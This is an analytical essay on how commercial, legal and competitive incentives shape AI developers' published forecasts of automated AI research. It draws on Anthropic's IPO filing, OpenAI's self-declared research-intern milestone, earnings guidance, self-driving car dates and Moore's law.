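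Shared evidence explains much of the agreement between Clark and Anthropic. Both rely heavily on benchmark trends, and Clark co-wrote Anthropic's essay. Anthropic was still more cautious than Clark had been a month earlier. Its essay gives no probability for an AI that builds its own successor and labels that stage "20XX?". According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, Anthropic considers the most likely future to be one in which humans keep control of AI research while AI speeds it up. Clark could believe this about the next year or two and still see a 60% chance of an AI that builds its own successor by the end of 2028, but the essay does not include his estimate.

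### Investors, recruits, customers, regulators and the public

Investors give developers the strongest reason to publish early dates. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that Anthropic had committed to about $895.4 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing. That is 13 times its annualized revenue for the third quarter of 2026. Anyone who buys the shares has to expect AI to become much more useful soon. Zvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's registration document, concludes that self-improving AI is the core of Anthropic's business plan, and that the company says it will lose to rivals without it.

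Recruitment probably gives developers another reason to publish optimistic forecasts. Sarma and colleagues observe that such forecasts attract talent as well as funding. An engineer who wants to help build AGI has to join before somebody else builds it, and one who fears AGI may want to join a company that takes the danger seriously. The number of people who join because of these forecasts is unknown.

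The effect on customers is less clear. A business choosing a supplier wants one whose models will keep improving, but it might wait to buy if a developer promises a far better model next year. Developers who charge by usage lose less from this than sellers of long licences, because their customers can start small and buy more when the new model arrives.

The prospect of regulation can give developers a reason to forecast either early or late dates. An early date makes new rules seem urgent, and complying with rules costs money, but large developers may still want to help write them, especially if smaller competitors would find compliance harder. Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) reports that Anthropic planned to raise the subject of self-improving AI with lawmakers, while OpenAI wants the law to require companies, itself included, to publicly track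 their progress towards it. Newsbeast's *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές*, a Greek report that relies on Politico, reports that Anthropic warned investors that its public positions on AI could lead to investigations, selective enforcement and unfavourable treatment in government purchasing.

The risk of public opposition gives developers a reason to publish later dates, or no dates at all. People who expect AI to take their jobs by 2028 have more reason to oppose a data centre nearby. Anthropic told investors that this kind of opposition had become better organised, according to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*.

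A developer's audiences can all read the same statement, so it can't easily forecast 2028 to investors and 2040 to voters, but it can change the emphasis. Zvi thought Anthropic's registration document played down both the danger and the company's willingness to pay for safety. But CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* notes that nearly a third of the document is about risk, including the possibility that self-improving models could pass on flaws that are hard to detect. Both descriptions can be accurate, because companies list risks at length partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, and the number of pages doesn't measure how worried they are.

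### Are early dates sales talk?

The forecasts arouse suspicion partly because of their timing. Bellan (2025) reported in *Sam Altman says OpenAI will have a 'legitimate AI researcher' by 2028* that OpenAI announced its dates on the day it completed its conversion into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had confidentially submitted a draft registration for an initial public offering. The essay on AI that builds itself appeared three days later. Fortune (2026) remarked in June that the company was urging an industry-wide pause just as it prepared to go public. A warning can also serve as advertising, because if Anthropic says that its next models may be too powerful to control, investors learn that it expects them to be powerful.

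A forecast's timing is weak evidence, though, when companies raise money this often. OpenAI and Anthropic have had some financing under way for most of the past two years, so almost any forecast would have appeared near a financing deal.

The usual reply is that a company interested only in sales would not invite governments to slow it down. Scientific American quotes Anthropic as saying it would be good for the world to have the option to slow or pause the most advanced development. A pause would be expensive for a company with so much computing to pay for. But Zvi read the registration document as saying that Anthropic would slow down only if the whole industry did. A company gives up less by calling for a joint pause than by pausing alone, and it may never give up anything if the others refuse.

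Developers also have internal evidence. Anthropic reports that in May 2026 its AI model, Claude, succeeded at 76% of its staff's most open-ended coding tasks, up 50 percentage points in six months. Anthropic also studied 129 moments in research sessions when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, and asked several Claude models what to do next. Its best model of November 2025 beat the researcher's choice 51% of the time, and its best model of April 2026 beat it 64% of the time. Because Anthropic picked moments when the researcher had done badly, the 64% doesn't show that Claude has better judgement than researchers. The improvement between models is more informative, and outsiders couldn't have measured it without access to the sessions.

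Some people without shares to sell also expect AI systems that can do research soon. The AI Futures Project forecasts a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, earlier than OpenAI's goal, though the project relied on METR's estimate from inside Anthropic to reach that date.

A reader can allow for a developer's incentive without ignoring its forecast. For example, she might think automated AI research has a 30% chance of arriving by 2029. If a forecaster with no stake in the date would publish an early one 90% of the time when the research will arrive by then and 30% of the time when it won't, his early date should raise her estimate to 56%. A developer that gains from early dates might publish one 90% of the time when the research will arrive by 2029 and 70% of the time when it won't. Its early date should raise her estimate only to 36%, while a late date should lower it to 12.5%. Better private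 evidence would make the developer less likely to publish an early date when the research won't arrive by 2029, so its early dates would be more convincing.

On this reasoning, Zuckerberg's remark about slow agents deserves more weight than another optimistic date, because Meta has spent heavily on AI and its investors would rather hear that progress is fast. The remark deserves less weight if he had a self-interested reason to make it, since an executive whose products are late may prefer to believe that the whole field is slow.

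Contracts are also evidence of what developers believe. Zvi quotes a report that Anthropic's agreements include $111 billion for Google's cloud and $110 billion for Amazon's, payable "regardless of actual usage". A company that privately expected AI progress to stall would be unwise to sign them. But they show only that Anthropic expects demand for computing, which it could do without expecting AI to build its own successor by 2028. Signing them also gives Anthropic another reason to keep investors optimistic.

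### Earnings guidance and self-driving cars

Many listed companies publish guidance, a forecast of their own revenue or profit for the next quarter or year. Like AI developers, they have private information, partly control the result and gain from being believed. Unlike AI developers' forecasts, guidance can be checked against the company's accounts within months. If a company falls short, its share price can drop the same day, so managers have reason to forecast a little low and then beat the forecast.

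Anthropic has been similarly cautious about its finances. According to IBTimes Australia, it told investors that it did not expect revenue to keep growing at comparable rates. Its third-quarter revenue was 47% above the second quarter's, a pace that would more than quadruple revenue in a year, so investors will soon see from its quarterly accounts whether growth has slowed. They can't use accounts to check a forecast that AI will do weeks of human work.

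ForkLog quotes Clark as saying that if fully automated AI research has not arrived by the end of 2028, he will think the current technology has some deficiency that only human invention can fix. Few AGI forecasters say in advance what they will conclude if their forecasts turn out to be wrong.

Carmakers' dates for self-driving cars are a closer precedent than guidance, because they concerned a new technology several years ahead. In 2016 Ford announced a fully self-driving car for ride services in 2021, and BMW aimed for the same year. Elon Musk said that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017. None of this happened on time, and in 2022 Ford and Volkswagen closed Argo AI, which was developing Ford's system.

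These companies had private evidence too, since their test cars could already drive themselves on many roads. But the cars still had to handle rare situations that seldom come up in a test drive, and progress on ordinary roads was a poor guide to how long that would take. Several companies forecast similar dates, around 2021, because they had seen similar demonstrations and were competing with one another. AI developers could make a similar mistake if success on well-defined tasks is weak evidence of the judgement needed to choose research problems, which Anthropic describes as a large remaining gap.

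Driverless cars did arrive roughly when the industry had said they would, but only from one developer in one place. Waymo, a sister company of Google, opened driverless rides to the public in part of the Phoenix area in 2020. AI software may spread faster than cars did, since a failed experiment usually does less harm than a crash. Tesla missed its date with little visible harm, and its shares rose many times over in the following years. If investors don't punish companies for missing a technology date, fear of missing one won't make executives cautious.

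### What American law protects

Investors in the United States can sue a company that misleads them, but a "safe harbour" that Congress created in 1995 generally protects companies from private lawsuits over forecasts that prove wrong. It applies if the company labelled the statement as a forecast and gave meaningful warnings about what might change the result, or if investors can't prove that the speaker knew the forecast was false.

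The protection has two limits that matter for AI developers. It covers only companies that must file regular public reports and people who speak for them, according to PolicyRisk's *Application of safe harbor for forward-looking statements*. The statute, in the text GovInfo publishes, also excludes any statement "made in connection with an initial public offering".

OpenAI is still private, so the safe harbour doesn't cover its March 2028 date. It didn't cover Anthropic's June essay either, whether or not a court would connect the essay with the offering, because Anthropic was private at the time. Alphabet and Meta, which have been public for years, qualify. Anthropic should now qualify for later statements unrelated to the offering.

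Private companies still have some protection under an older doctrine called "bespeaks caution". Courts apply it to both public and private companies, according to the law firm Venable's *Forward-Looking Statements* (2024). It protects predictions made with enough cautionary language and no intent to deceive. Accurate qualifications such as "if this trend holds" may therefore also help protect a company legally.

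Amanda Rose, a law professor, told the American securities regulator that excluding IPOs from the safe harbour prevents nearly all public projections by management at that stage, which harms investors. If she is right, a company says least about its expected future when it is asking the public for money, and investors have to rely on earlier essays, interviews and newsletters, which face less legal scrutiny than a registration document.

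Registration documents are valuable for the same reason. Investors can sue over a material false statement in one without having to prove that the company meant to deceive them. Anthropic's statement there that self-improving AI is central to its business is therefore better evidence of its real plans than the same claim in a blog post, but it is still weak evidence of when such AI will arrive.

### OpenAI grades its research intern

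On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced that, "according to our measurements", it had met its goal of an automated research intern. It defined the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) objected that OpenAI itself had set the goal, written the definition, taken the measurements and published the result.

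The goal may have become easier. Six months earlier, AI Productivity's *OpenAI's September 2026 Deadline for an AI Research Intern* had described the promised system as one that would run experiments autonomously, analyse data and make small discoveries. That description is the website's paraphrase and may exaggerate what OpenAI promised.

Some of OpenAI's evidence measures activity more than success. By mid-August, its research staff were using 3.1 workdays of AI agents' effort for each workday of human labour. To measure success, OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had completed the tasks researchers gave them, and left out sessions with an uncertain outcome. Success rates generally rose between January and July. But over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention, and the definition includes tasks several times as long.

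OpenAI could still be right, since human interns also need help and the definition allows for human direction. But the definition sets no required success rate, so a system could qualify whether it completes a third of such tasks or nearly all of them. OpenAI published its methods and calls its measurements preliminary.

Anthropic also uses a version of Claude to judge whether Claude's coding sessions succeeded. A lenient judge would inflate every month's success rate but would distort the trend less, unless it became more lenient over time. Outside evaluators could reduce this problem if they and developers agreed in advance on the tasks, the success rate and the amount of help allowed. METR's study of Anthropic's internal data was a step in that direction, although readers could not see most of its reasoning.

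The problem also affects any attempt to score developers as forecasters. OpenAI named September 2026 and then declared success that month, so its forecast would count as perfect in a statistical test, even though OpenAI also decided what counted as success.

### Forecasts that become targets

A developer can also make its own forecast come true by working towards it. AI Productivity cites an MIT Technology Review report that OpenAI refocused its whole research operation on building an AI researcher. If the report is accurate, meeting the September date would show more about what OpenAI can do when it concentrates on one goal than about how well it can predict AI progress that it does not control.

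The best-known forecast of this kind is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of the chipmaker Intel, later called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because every company knew it would fall behind if it didn't keep up that pace. Sarma and colleagues describe how the Semiconductor Industry Association then based its technology roadmaps on the law. A new generation of chips needs new machines, materials and design software, and each supplier has to start work years before the chip exists. A common date allowed them all to be ready at once. A company that privately expected slower progress still had to plan for the published pace, since its competitors would.

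Forecasts of AI spending may now work in a similar way. Press reports have put OpenAI's projected spending on compute through 2030 at about $600 billion, then $750 billion, then $856 billion, which is 43% above the first figure. If the extra money bought 43% more compute, the increase would equal less than three months of growth at the recent rate, with training compute growing fivefold a year. The revisions matter more to the companies that have to build the chips, power stations and data centres.

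Suppose a chipmaker will build a new factory only if it expects OpenAI and its rivals to buy most of the output. If it believes the $856 billion projection, it builds the factory, and OpenAI can spend the money on the chips. If it expects $600 billion, it doesn't build the factory, and OpenAI can't spend much more than that because there are no more chips to buy. Either forecast would come true if the chipmaker believed it, so its accuracy would not show that the forecaster had understood demand.

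Rivals strengthen this effect. A developer that sees OpenAI planning to spend more has to reserve chips early or risk finding none left. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports that Anthropic agreed to pay up to $120.5 billion for capacity from SpaceXAI, a competitor that develops the Grok models. A data centre that one developer builds because of its own forecast can therefore help another meet its forecast.

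Suppliers are also funding some of the demand they expect. According to The Tech Portal, AMD, Broadcom, Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC, which all make chips or rent out computing, bought $26 billion of Anthropic's shares alongside its IPO. Anthropic can spend the money on their products, which makes its plans more likely to succeed. It also makes a supplier's optimistic sales forecast poor confirmation of Anthropic's forecast, since the supplier may be repeating what Anthropic told it.

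### Where the plans can break

The loop can continue only as long as someone funds it. Anthropic had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September 2026. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* puts the company's own proceeds from the offering at about $79.4 billion. Together with the suppliers' $26 billion, these sums total about $237 billion, or 26% of Anthropic's commitments. Only $69.8 billion falls due within a year, so the company faces no immediate shortage. But paying the rest would take all of its revenue for nearly ten years at the third quarter's rate.

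Customers pay Anthropic largely by usage, while many of its infrastructure costs are fixed. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports the company's warning that slower growth could therefore strain its finances and increase the risk of default. Pessimism about timelines can also be self-fulfilling. If investors lost confidence that AI would arrive early, they might lend less, developers would buy less compute, and AI might arrive later as a result.

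EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) reports that OpenAI cut its fundraising target from $30 billion to at most $20 billion, and the valuation it sought from at least $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion, after investors showed less interest than it had hoped. Anthropic's record share sale had taken place less than two weeks earlier, so investors seem to doubt OpenAI's terms rather than AI in general.

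Shortages of chips or electricity can delay even well-funded AI developers. Anthropic depends on advanced chips from Taiwan, where an earthquake or a conflict with China could stop production, and efforts to make them elsewhere are at an early stage. Its June essay also lists the pace of chip manufacturing and of new connections to the electricity grid as possible limits. Such limits would delay every developer at once, including those whose research was on schedule.

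A developer can also choose to miss a date it has forecast. On the day of the IPO, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that the company's systems are safe and under human control, whatever the business or political pressure. If Anthropic keeps that promise, the arrival of its systems will depend on safety test results as well as on how fast its models improve, so a late arrival would not show that it had misjudged the technology.
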